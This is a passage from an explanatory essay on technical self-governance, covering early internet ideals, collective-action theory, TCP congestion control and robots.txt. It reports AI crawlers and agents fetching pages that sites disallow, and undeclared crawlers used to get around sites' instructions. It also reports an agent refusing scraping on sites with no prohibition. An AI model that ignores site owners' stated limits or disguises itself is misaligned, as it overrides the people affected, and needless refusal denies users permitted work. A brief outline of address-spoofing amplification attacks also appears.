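# Did Self-Organizing Technical Systems Govern Themselves? The Record from the Early Internet to AI

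## The claim and how to test it

Self-governance of a technology means that the people and firms who build or use it make and enforce its rules, and governments mostly do not intervene. The internet is the best-known example. It grew from a research network into a worldwide medium through the work of many separate networks, programmers and users, none of whom could direct the others. Such an arrangement is a self-organizing ecosystem, in which many independent people, firms or programs share a technical system that none of them controls.

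During the 1990s, engineers, activists, legal scholars and eventually the US government argued that self-organizing technical systems would handle their own problems better than outside authorities could. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, held a similar belief about finance, that banks would police their own risks. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI), where companies write their own safety rules and programs increasingly deal with one another directly.

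### Four statements from the 1990s

In July 1992 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, spoke to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Near the end of his talk, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, he showed a slide rejecting "kings, presidents and voting" and professing belief in "rough consensus and running code". The line later appeared on T-shirts, according to an account on Elon University's website. It describes a way of choosing standards in which a proposal succeeds because most engineers accept it and someone has already made it work.

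Clark did not extend that confidence to safety. He called security "the problem we love to ignore" and summarized the current plan as leaving it to the machines at the edges of the network and praying. He thought the community was good at responding to short-term reality and building things that work, but bad at setting long-term direction. He asked the audience whether the group could agree on how serious the security danger was, rank it against other dangers, steer research money towards it and then hold a steady course, and he left those questions open.

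The far broader claim came from John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group. On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that penalized indecent speech online. Barlow replied from Davos the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow 1996). He told governments that they had "no moral right to rule us" and no means of enforcement that anyone online had reason to fear. He wrote that the network's unwritten codes already gave it more order than governments could impose. Where real wrongs occurred, "we will identify them and address them by our means." He did not describe those means, but he expected governance to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the common good. Greenberg (2016) reported in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* that Barlow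 still stood by the text.

In *Law And Borders*, the legal scholars Johnson and Post (1996) explained the mechanism that Barlow left out. They observed that a government's power, and its citizens' consent to that power, are tied to a territory, whereas a web page appears everywhere at once. They thought attempts to control the flow of data across borders "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that wanted to take part in world trade, because there was too much traffic to inspect and a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They added that if Minnesota could regulate every gambling site its residents could reach, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American companies on the same ground.

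Johnson and Post expected order to come instead from the people who ran the systems, who could banish users by revoking their passwords. They regarded this power as an extremely strong tool. Users could also act against offenders, for example by shunning them or sending them floods of messages, known as "mailbombs". Johnson and Post compared the result to the Law Merchant, the commercial rules that medieval traders developed because local lords understood little of long-distance trade. Even for fraud, they argued, Minnesota had no special right to prohibit a Ponzi scheme on a web page in the Cayman Islands, while system operators had an interest in keeping their territory safe and a better chance of enforcing their own rules. Both still expected enforcement to be necessary. In *Lawmaking and Law Enforcement in Cyberspace*, Johnson (1994) had already written that discussion and social pressure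 would probably not suffice once newcomers arrived and more money was at stake.

The idea became official US policy on 1 July 1997, when the White House released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector must lead. The *Framework* argued that government rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and that unnecessary ones would reduce supply and raise prices. In the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), Clinton told federal agencies to encourage, "wherever appropriate", industry self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry or company writes and enforces for itself. He also set a target of twelve months for industry and privacy groups to have effective codes of conduct on privacy.

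The same policy was the most influential endorsement of self-regulation, but it also reserved the government's right to end it. The White House wrote that it would face growing pressure to step in if industry and technology did not deal with privacy, and that children's data might require government action. The policy also treated copyright and consumer fraud as matters for public law from the start.

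### Impossible, unnecessary or harmful

These statements mix three factual claims about outside rule: that it could not work, that nobody needed it, and that it would do damage. Barlow made all three. Johnson and Post mainly argued the first, and the White House the third. Each claim needs different evidence, and none proves another. If the law fails to stop a fraud, for example, the fraud may keep growing, so the law's failure is no reason to think that the victims are coping.

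The claim of impossibility is the easiest to check, because a few clear cases of successful enforcement defeat its strong version. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argued early on, in *Against Cyberanarchy*, that online dealings still involve people in one territory dealing with people in another, and that states had long applied their laws to foreign conduct with local effects. For example, the US Supreme Court had held London reinsurers liable under American antitrust law for conduct that was legal in England. The fate of the speech law that provoked Barlow also counts against the claim. The Supreme Court struck down the law's indecency rules on constitutional grounds, so one branch of the state removed what the other two had enacted. None of this refutes the weaker claim that enforcement across borders is slow and incomplete.

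The claim that outside rule is unnecessary matters most for safety. If it is true, participants' own efforts will reduce harm to a tolerable level. Testing the claim that outside rule is harmful requires comparing it with private rule, which also has drawbacks and leads to mistakes. Barlow also claimed that governments had no moral right to rule online, which no count of frauds or break-ins could settle.

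Goldsmith and his opponents were closer on one point than the tone of the debate suggests. He accepted private ordering for default rules, which the parties to a deal may change to suit themselves. He objected to it for mandatory rules, many of which exist to protect people outside the deal. Johnson and Post asked states to defer only where online rules did not seriously damage "the vital interests of others who never visit this new space". Economists call a harm or benefit that an action brings to outsiders an externality. The dispute is largely about how much of online life produces serious externalities, as insecure computers, junk mail and fraud often do.

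### What "it governed itself" can hide

A harm can decline in at least three different ways without a legislature passing a law, though people may say in each case that the system governed itself.

In emergent coordination, a common practice spreads because participants adopt it one by one, and nobody can compel them to. Early network etiquette spread partly this way.

Another is enforcement by a gatekeeper, a private party on whom so many others depend that its refusal to deal with someone works as a penalty. Gatekeepers range from Johnson and Post's system operator, who has power over one forum, to a company that controls access for most of the world's users. Even if government is absent, such a company is plainly in charge, and the outcome depends on what it wants and whom it answers to.

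The remaining possibility is private action under threat of law, where firms act because they expect government to step in if they fail. Political scientists call this expectation the "shadow of hierarchy". The American privacy codes of 1997 began under such a threat. A threat can weaken once firms have promised to act. The political scientist Adrienne Heritier found this in two European industries, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. The prospect of legislation prompted firms to regulate themselves, but once their promises had headed it off, the pressure to carry them out was weak, and performance depended on each sector's market incentives. A threat can also backfire. When the European Commission threatened tighter rules for freight carried by a combination of road, rail and ship, the industry's attempt at self-regulation collapsed, and the existing rules ended up looser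 than before.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to repeat a success. Emergent coordination requires participants whose interests already align, a gatekeeper requires concentrated power, and a threat requires a government able and willing to carry it out.

### Two problems with different incentives

Whether a practice can spread without compulsion depends mostly on what each participant gains by following it. Two small examples with invented numbers illustrate this.

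Suppose ten people exchange documents, and a shared file format is worth 5 to each of them, but only if all ten use it. Once they all do, anyone who switches to another format drops from 5 to 0, so nobody has to police the agreement. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from a common rule and no one gains by breaking it alone. The hard part is getting started, because a person who adopts the format while the others do not gets nothing. Rough consensus and running code suit this situation well, because a respected engineer's recommendation or a free program that already works may be enough to move the whole group.

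Suppose each of ten networks can install a filter that stops it from sending out harmful traffic. A filter costs its owner 3 and gives each of the ten networks, including the owner, a benefit of 1. If only one network installs a filter, it ends up 2 worse off, although the group as a whole gains 7 (10 in benefits minus the cost of 3). If all ten install filters, each gains 7. But if one holds out, it gains 9 from the others' filters at no cost, while the other nine gain 6 each.

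| Other networks with a filter | Payoff if you install one | Payoff if you do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

In every row, a network's payoff is 2 higher without the filter. With *k* other networks filtering, an installer gets *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2, and a holdout gets *k*. This is a collective-action problem. All the networks would gain if all of them filtered, but each does better by leaving it to the rest. The problem has the form of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classifies collective action in general this way. A respected engineer's recommendation does little here, because the networks may all agree that filtering is right and still not filter.

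Either of two changes to the example would alter the result. If someone, such as a government or a gatekeeper, can impose a penalty of more than 2 on networks without a filter, installing one becomes the better choice for each network. The result also changes if one company owns four of the ten networks. Each filter it installs costs it 3 and brings it 4, so it will equip all four out of self-interest. It nets 4 in total, or 1 per network, while each of the six small networks gets 4 at no cost.

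### Olson's pessimism and Ostrom's exceptions

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that in a large group, rational and self-interested people "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless somebody coerces them or rewards them individually for contributing. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, which Olson said contradicted their own premise that people are self-interested. He argued that his conclusion holds even when the group agrees unanimously on the goal and how to reach it, which implies that a large institution that works by consensus cannot rely on agreement alone to make its members contribute.

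Olson's reasoning depends on the share of the benefit each member receives. In *Collective Action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) explained that with ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he or she does for the group, and with a million members, a millionth. The ten networks fit this formula exactly, since a filter worth 10 in total returns 1 to its owner.

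Olson thought groups could overcome this problem in two ways. Members of small groups can bargain because each notices what the others do, although they usually stop short of the best level of effort. Large groups need what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they contributed. Labour unions made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offered their members insurance, certification and referrals. Olson also described "the exploitation of the great by the small", in which the member with the most at stake provides the good and the rest enjoy it free, as with the company with four networks. If he was right, very large firms would be the first to adopt security measures that mainly protect strangers, if any firm does so voluntarily.

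The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that failure is less general than this theory suggests. She and her colleagues went through more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources to find those with usable detail about the users and their rules. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organization at all. Ostrom first looked for particular rules that went with success and gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. The lasting systems did share some broader features:

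- Everyone knows who belongs to the group and where the resource begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also pay more.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Monitors who answer to the users, or are users themselves, watch both behaviour and the state of the resource.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
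- Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing.
- The government recognizes the users' right to make rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

A later review found support for these conditions in about two thirds of the more than 100 studies it covered. Laboratory experiments helped explain why the conditions work. Ostrom's group gave eight people tokens to invest in a common resource. The group would do best by investing 36 tokens in total, but the theory of self-interested play predicted that it would invest 64. Players who could not talk to each other overused the resource even more than the theory predicted. Talking face to face improved results considerably, though nothing bound the players to their promises. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, reaching about 90 percent of the optimum after subtracting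 the cost of the fines.

Ostrom's work therefore supports Barlow less than it may seem to. Her successful groups enforced their rules, and the state at least left them alone. An online forum with passwords and an active operator can satisfy much of the list. But the internet as a whole is open to anyone, banned users can return under new names, and the origin of traffic is often hard to establish. This looks more like the anonymous version of the experiment, in which the pessimistic prediction held up fairly well.

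### Four questions for each case

Theory gives reasons to expect self-governance to succeed in some places and fail in others. Finding out what happened in a particular case requires asking four questions.

1. Did the harm fall? The number of firms that signed a code, or of networks that installed a filter, measures effort. Harm needs its own measure, and it may simply have moved to less protected users.
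2. Whose act made it fall? If thousands of operators changed their practice and a dominant company began to refuse connections in the same year, the order of events and the size of each effect matter.
3. What state backing lay behind it? Law, regulation, prosecution and public funding all count as state intervention when governments use them to change how participants behave. The threat of law belongs here too, and so do the courts that enforce private contracts. The internet had such backing from the beginning: the 1997 Framework acknowledged that government helped to finance its early development.
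4. What is the counterfactual, that is, what would have happened without the measure? A similar country, network or period that lacked it gives the best evidence. A simple comparison of before and after is weak, because technology and offenders change as well.

The last question is usually the hardest, and the absence of a disaster does not answer it. Clark said in 1992, "Things get worse slowly. People adjust." In the same talk, he noted that firewalls, which screen traffic between a private network and the rest of the internet, were already spreading in response to poor security. He disliked the mail relays that came with them because relays break the universal connection that made new services easy to introduce. Break-ins might then decline while the network became less open for everyone, and a count of break-ins would not measure that loss.

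### Which cases get counted

Even a careful test misleads if it is applied only to famous successes, and one attempt at a more systematic search shows how hard this is to avoid. As a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Jia Yuan Loke looked for past cases in which private actors had limited a technology's risks with little help from government. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), he gathered 20 leads from internet searches, the literature and colleagues. He spent one or two hours on each, then rated it high (5), moderate (3) or low (1) on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven cases seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and he kept six of them after dropping one for lack of information.

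The two most successful of the six were the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Such efforts seemed more likely where the danger was vivid, the field was small, the government was ready to step in, and gatekeepers and well-known scientists were supportive. Szilard's campaign, however, faced no threat of regulation. Governments usually made the private rules official afterwards.

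Loke called the ratings highly subjective and doubted how far the findings would generalize, since several of the six cases came from biotechnology. The scoring also gave too little weight to harm to third parties, which turns an easy coordination problem into a hard collective-action problem. That criterion counted half as much as each of the other two, so an effort that scored 5 on those and 1 on third-party harm would still average 4.2 out of 5. The search started from efforts that others had already documented. Dangers that nobody tried to control leave few such records, which makes self-governance look more common than it was.

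There is also a bias in the other direction. Loke looked for specific, concrete efforts, and acknowledged that this approach had probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually. Much of the internet's technical order developed that way, as one operator after another adopted a practice that already worked for others.

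## Voluntary technical standards: internet congestion and web crawlers

Most of the internet's technical rules have no legal force, and the people who write them cannot enforce them. In the late 1980s a few programmers introduced one such rule, which changed how computers share a crowded link, and it spread across the network. Under another, websites began in the 1990s to publish lists of pages that automated programs should leave alone. The major search engines generally respected those lists, but many AI systems now do not.

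### How the IETF decides

The IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", came from Clark's 1992 talk. The organization does its technical work in groups that each handle one problem, and anyone may join a group's mailing list and argue. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick 2014) explains that the IETF has no members, so there is no way to determine who could vote. Instead, a chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus, and anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal.

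At a meeting, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum only helps the chair decide where to begin. If design A draws the louder hum, the chair can ask its opponents what is wrong with it, and the group then works through their objections. The group may change the design or conclude that the flaw is real but not worth fixing, but it may not ignore the objection.

Resnick illustrated this with a protocol that a hundred people support. A few others object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers their objection, there is no consensus, however many people support the protocol. In another example, a company recruits a hundred people to back its favourite algorithm, and the chair may disregard them if they offer no new argument. Resnick wrote partly to complain that chairs had begun to treat hums as votes.

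The IETF also reserves its highest grade of standard for designs that already have independent implementations that work together. But it does not try to make anyone use a standard. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for those who choose to do it, and rules out "any attempt to police its usage". The procedure can therefore reject bad designs, but whether a good one spreads depends on what its adopters gain.

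### The congestion collapse of 1986

Computers send data over the internet in small pieces called packets. Most of the early internet's traffic used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive and the sender resends any packet whose acknowledgement takes too long. The sender transmits more packets while it waits for acknowledgements, and the number of unacknowledged packets it keeps in transit at once is called its window.

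In October 1986, when the internet had about 10,000 users, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson, a network researcher at the laboratory, described this first "congestion collapse" and its repair in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, workstations were sending data at 10 million bits per second to routers whose long-distance lines carried 56,000. Jacobson and Mike Karels, of Berkeley's Unix group, spent six months trying to work out why the network had failed, and made progress when they asked how it had ever worked at all.

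The rule for resending packets caused the trouble. When packets arrive at a router faster than it can pass them on, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router discards the rest. The standard advice was to resend a packet if no acknowledgement arrived within about twice the average round-trip time. Longer queues delayed acknowledgements, so a sender's timer often ran out while the packet was still waiting. The sender then sent a duplicate, which lengthened the queue and caused more timers to run out. The lines stayed busy, but much of the traffic was copies of data that would have arrived anyway.

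Jacobson calculated that the standard timer could handle loads of at most 30 percent of the network's capacity. During a later collapse, the Arpanet (the military-funded research network from which the internet grew) was running at 75 percent, a load at which round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen. In one recorded transfer, the sender transmitted almost all the data at least twice and some of it five times.

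### Jacobson's remedy

Jacobson started from a principle he called the conservation of packets. Once a transfer is running steadily, the sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left it. The sender times new packets by the acknowledgements it receives, which return no faster than the slowest link on the path can deliver packets, so it settles at the speed of that link.

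A new transfer has no acknowledgements to wait for. Older programs began by sending a full window at once, and on a typical path this burst reached the first router at about 200 times the speed of the line beyond it. Jacobson's "slow start" begins with a window of one packet and adds one for every acknowledgement. Each packet brings back one acknowledgement, so the window doubles with each round trip and reaches 32 packets after five.

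Jacobson also corrected the timer so that it tracked how much the round-trip time varied, as well as its average, and waited longer when the variation was large. After that, an expired timer nearly always meant that a packet was lost, and on most paths a lost packet meant that a queue had overflowed. Senders could therefore treat an expired timer as a signal of congestion, one that every existing network already provided.

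In the last part of the remedy, the sender uses that signal to adjust its window, halving it when a packet is lost and adding about one packet per round trip while packets get through. In the 1988 version, the sender first cuts the window to a single packet after a loss, then uses slow start to climb back to half its previous size. Jacobson copied this pattern of gradual increase and sharp decrease from a scheme by Raj Jain and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, after hearing Jain present it at an IETF meeting.

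The rule also tends to even out the shares of competing senders. Suppose two senders use a link that can hold 20 packets at a time, one with a window of 16 and the other 4. Both lose a packet whenever their windows add up to 20.

| Loss | Windows before | Windows after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 and 4 | 8 and 2 | 6 |
| Second | 13 and 7 | 6.5 and 3.5 | 3 |
| Third | 11.5 and 8.5 | 5.75 and 4.25 | 1.5 |

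Each loss halves both windows, so their total falls from 20 packets to 10. Each sender then adds one packet per round trip, which brings the total back to 20 after five trips. The halving cuts the gap between the windows in half and the additions leave it unchanged, so the senders approach 10 packets each, although neither has any information about the other. If they doubled their windows after the halving instead, they would go from 8 and 2 back to 16 and 4.

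Transfers on a real link don't always share it equally. Jacobson ran four at once over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, another got 0.5, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions and the senders used the whole link, but two got 8 kilobytes per second and the other two got 4.5 because their receivers sent acknowledgements in different patterns.

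### Why it spread, and whether cheating pays

Jacobson and Karels put the new algorithms into Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, so anyone who installed the updated system got them automatically. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* points out that few operating systems needed the change and that the people able to make it formed a small community. The algorithms required no changes inside the network, whereas Jain's scheme required a new marker in every packet and a change to every router.

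The change also helped a computer that adopted it alone. In Jacobson's test of a single transfer, the old software delivered 7 kilobytes per second and the new software 16, or about 19 if the transfer lasted a minute. The old software lost most of that speed by filling its own path with duplicates. Adopting slow start and the better timer was therefore more like adopting the shared file format in the earlier examples than adopting the network filters, and it was even easier because the first adopter benefited immediately.

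Halving the window, by contrast, leaves room for other senders. If the sender with the window of 16 ignores losses and stays there while the second sender follows the rule, the second drops from 4 to 2, climbs back to 4 and drops again, averaging about 3 of the 20. The first has to resend some lost packets but otherwise does very well. Jacobson noted that if the old senders had resent only the packets that routers actually discarded, their behaviour would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive". He wrote that computers at the edges of the network could prevent overload but could not ensure fair shares, and he wanted routers to discard more packets from any sender that took too much.

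Few people have cheated deliberately, probably because the code sits deep in the operating system and ordinary users never touch it. But a company that runs its own servers can replace it, as Google did with BBR, an algorithm it introduced in 2016. Older algorithms wait for a lost packet before they slow down, whereas BBR estimates how fast the slowest link can carry data and sends at about that rate. Google wanted higher speed and shorter queues, but BBR did not share links equally with the older algorithms. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) described a single BBR transfer taking about 40 percent of a link even against 16 transfers that used older algorithms. An equal share would have been about 6 percent.

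Google has since revised BBR. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024) tested the third version in *Promises and Potential of BBRv3* and found that, under a wide range of conditions, it still struggled to share links evenly with Cubic, the most widely used loss-based method. The objection about selfish senders is therefore partly right, because a large company can change how links are shared on its own and the IETF cannot stop it. But the widespread use of BBR has not brought back congestion collapse, which would hurt Google's users along with everyone else's.

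The evidence that the 1988 algorithms worked is unusually good, because Jacobson compared old and new software on the same link. Their effect on the whole internet is harder to establish. In 1995, some of Cisco's customers were still reporting catastrophic congestion, and Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, predicted that growing traffic would bring the internet down. The internet did not collapse, and Systems Approach gives congestion control much of the credit, while conceding that nobody can test what would have happened without it.

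### What the government funded and ordered

No authority told computer makers to adopt Jacobson's algorithms, so their spread counts as emergent coordination. But the state had a far larger role in the network on which they spread. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the Arpanet and for the design of TCP/IP, the set of protocols that includes TCP. It also funded the Berkeley Unix group whose software included the algorithms, and Jacobson acknowledged support from the Department of Energy.

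Adopting TCP/IP was itself compulsory. The Arpanet had used an older protocol, NCP, and the Defense Department ordered every computer on the network to switch by 1 January 1983. Vint Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP, recalled in *How the Internet Came to Be* that the managers pressed sites to switch by disabling NCP for one day in the middle of 1982 and for two days that autumn. On 1 January they turned it off for good. The department could solve this coordination problem by decree because it controlled the network.

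Names and numbers needed a central authority for longer. An address such as example.com must lead to the same place for everyone, so somebody has to keep the root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com. The computer scientist Jon Postel did much of this work for years under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked the operators of the servers that distribute the root to take their copy from his computer instead of from the government's contractor, and eight of them did. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser behind the 1997 *Framework*, demanded that Postel reverse the change, and Postel did. Goldsmith and Tim Wu tell the story in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006).

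Later that year a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the task. It worked under an agreement, and then a contract, with the US Commerce Department, which reviewed changes to the root before they took effect. That arrangement ended on 1 October 2016.

### Robots.txt, a convention that costs the crawler

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Crawlers sometimes overloaded early websites, so in 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each site post a plain text file, robots.txt, in a standard place. The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should not fetch. The IETF published a formal specification in 2022, long after the practice had become common. The file does not block crawlers, so it works only if their owners program them to read and follow it.

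A crawler that obeys a website's restrictions misses pages that less scrupulous rivals will collect, and the website gets the benefit. Search engine companies had reason to accept this because they needed the continued goodwill of website owners, who let the crawlers in because search engines sent them readers.

AI systems weaken that exchange because they can answer a question without sending the reader to a website. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. According to *terms.txt* (2026), they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits when Google showed no AI summary and in 8 percent when it did, although Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Websites were already using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in large training collections under such restrictions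 rose from almost none to more than 5 percent, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites.

### How often AI systems comply

TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, supplies the most widely cited figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* for the second quarter of 2025 reported that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3 percent earlier. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that the share had reached 30 percent by the fourth quarter. For ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a person asks ChatGPT a question, it was 42 percent.

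These numbers call for caution because TollBit sells publishers a system for charging bots and gains if they lose faith in robots.txt. The percentages also rise when more sites forbid access, even if no crawler changes its behaviour. TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 used a different measure, so it does not show whether the rate has fallen since. In Europe, about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that the sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT-User and two other fetchers did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

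Part of the gap comes from a dispute about what robots.txt covers. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, on the ground that a person, not a crawler, has requested the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, according to its documentation. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. The argument for an exemption has some force, because nobody expects an ordinary web browser to consult robots.txt. But a fetcher's visit may bring the publisher no reader and no advertising income.

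Other evidence fits the idea that crawlers comply less when compliance is more burdensome. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that bots obey stricter directives less often. Some companies have also concealed their crawlers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for more than a fifth of all domains, reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' instructions.

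AI agents, which fetch pages as one step in a longer task, do not follow a site's rules by default either. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents built on six models from around the start of 2026 to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. With no further instruction, five of the six almost never obeyed the prohibition, and the sixth, Grok, obeyed it 11 percent of the time. When the prompt included the site's rules in full, the agents based on GPT, Claude and Gemini each refrained from scraping in more than 70 percent of cases, while the Qwen agent still did so in only 2.9 percent.

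When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused 99.7 percent of the time, but it also refused for 98.5 percent of the sites that had no prohibition. The 180 people who took the same test complied about as rarely as the agents. Most of this evidence concerns terms of service, because only 602 of the 1,626 sites stated their prohibition in robots.txt.

### The IETF's attempt at a standard for AI preferences

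A publisher can use robots.txt to tell a named crawler to stay away from a page, but the file has no standard way to allow one use, such as search, while refusing another, such as AI training. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group to create a shared vocabulary for such preferences. The group's charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* pages, excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training, so the group could at most make it easier for publishers to state their preferences.

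According to Open Future (2026), participants in the IETF group seemed close to agreement after a meeting in London in 2025, but then split over whether the vocabulary should have a broad category for the use of content by AI systems after training. The split was not resolved, and the editors kept the category in the draft. A final call for objections ended without consensus, and by March 2026 the group's chairs were cutting contentious terms to finish a minimal version. The target date had already slipped by a year, to August 2026. That month, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still warned readers that the draft did not reflect consensus.

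Publishers and AI companies disagree about who should benefit from web content, and they cannot settle that with a better argument about the design of robots.txt.

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a common signal for refusing AI training (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed the signal in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Under the draft, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt entry but puts a token for a purpose, such as training, where a crawler's name would normally go.

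The shared opt-out signal solves a coordination problem, because publishers have had to keep separate rules for each company's crawlers. It does little about the incentive to disobey. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and promises implementation "in the coming months". The companies will also apply the signal somewhat differently. Google will extend it to grounding, in which the Gemini model draws on web pages while composing an answer, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will stop treating two older page markings as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their protection unless they switch.

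### Blocking, payment and law

Publishers have meanwhile begun to rely on measures that do not need the crawler's cooperation. People Inc., a magazine publisher, began to block unapproved bots at the start of 2026, and the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000. Dow Jones changed its robots.txt files in May to disallow every bot except those on an approved list. The *Wall Street Journal*'s list has more than 60 entries, Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. Three belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Dow Jones now uses the file as a first step in negotiating. Only about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default.

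Cloudflare can act on a much larger scale. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements of domains new to its service. If a customer blocks training, Cloudflare also blocks crawlers that combine training with search, and it named Google's main crawler as an example. PPC Land reported that the company called the loss of trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". This is enforcement by a gatekeeper, though a crawler that passes for a human visitor may still get through.

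Blocking can hurt the publisher as well. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news sites using robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A small site that cannot absorb this loss and has no licensing deal to offset it may have to let the crawlers in.

The remaining option is legal action. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that the company would try to persuade AI firms to pay and would sue those that refused. American courts have not settled how far a site can exclude an AI agent that acts for one of the site's users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court set aside a preliminary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The agent's developer had chosen not to have it identify itself.

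The European Union has gone further towards giving robots.txt legal weight. Its 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders refuse commercial text and data mining, and they can do so in machine-readable form for online material. AI companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt when collecting training data.

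## Protections that mainly benefit others: forged addresses and hijacked routes

Slow start helped the computer that adopted it, so nobody had to enforce it. The same engineering community has recommended two security measures that offer their adopters less. One is source address validation, a filter that stops a network's users from sending packets with a false return address but does almost nothing for the network that installs it. The other is a signed record of which network may announce a given block of addresses. It protects whoever signs it only if other networks check announcements against it and reject the false ones.

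The IETF published its current advice on the filter in 2000, and many networks still do not follow it. The standard for signed records dates from 2012, and by June 2026 the records covered about two thirds of the internet's routes.

### How a forged address becomes an attack

Every packet carries its sender's address as well as its destination. Routers need only the destination to deliver it, and any computer can write in a false sender, a practice known as spoofing. An attacker can use this to turn other people's servers against a victim:

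1. The attacker finds servers that answer short requests with long replies, such as those that look up domain names.
2. The attacker sends them requests that carry the victim's address as the sender.
3. The servers send their replies to the victim, whose connection fills up until ordinary traffic cannot get through.

If a 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte reply, an attacker who can send 100 million bits per second can direct 5 billion at the victim. The victim sees only the servers' addresses, which makes the attacker hard to trace. Attacks that relied on forged addresses hit the software site GitHub in 2018, at 1.35 trillion bits per second, and Amazon in 2020, at about 2.3 trillion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *OSAVRoute* that the security company Netscout counted 3.8 million amplification attacks in the second half of 2024.

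Forging an address can also get its real owner blocked. In April 2019 someone sent suspicious scans across the internet that appeared to come from large American banks. Security products then blocked the banks' addresses, so people who used those products could not reach the banks.

Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, advised internet providers to check the sender's address on packets from their customers and discard those with a forged one. Engineers know the document as BCP 38, for "best current practice". The check works best close to the sender, because the customer's own provider knows which addresses the customer holds. The victim's provider doesn't know this, so the victim depends on networks it has no dealings with to run the check.

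### Who pays for the filter and who gains

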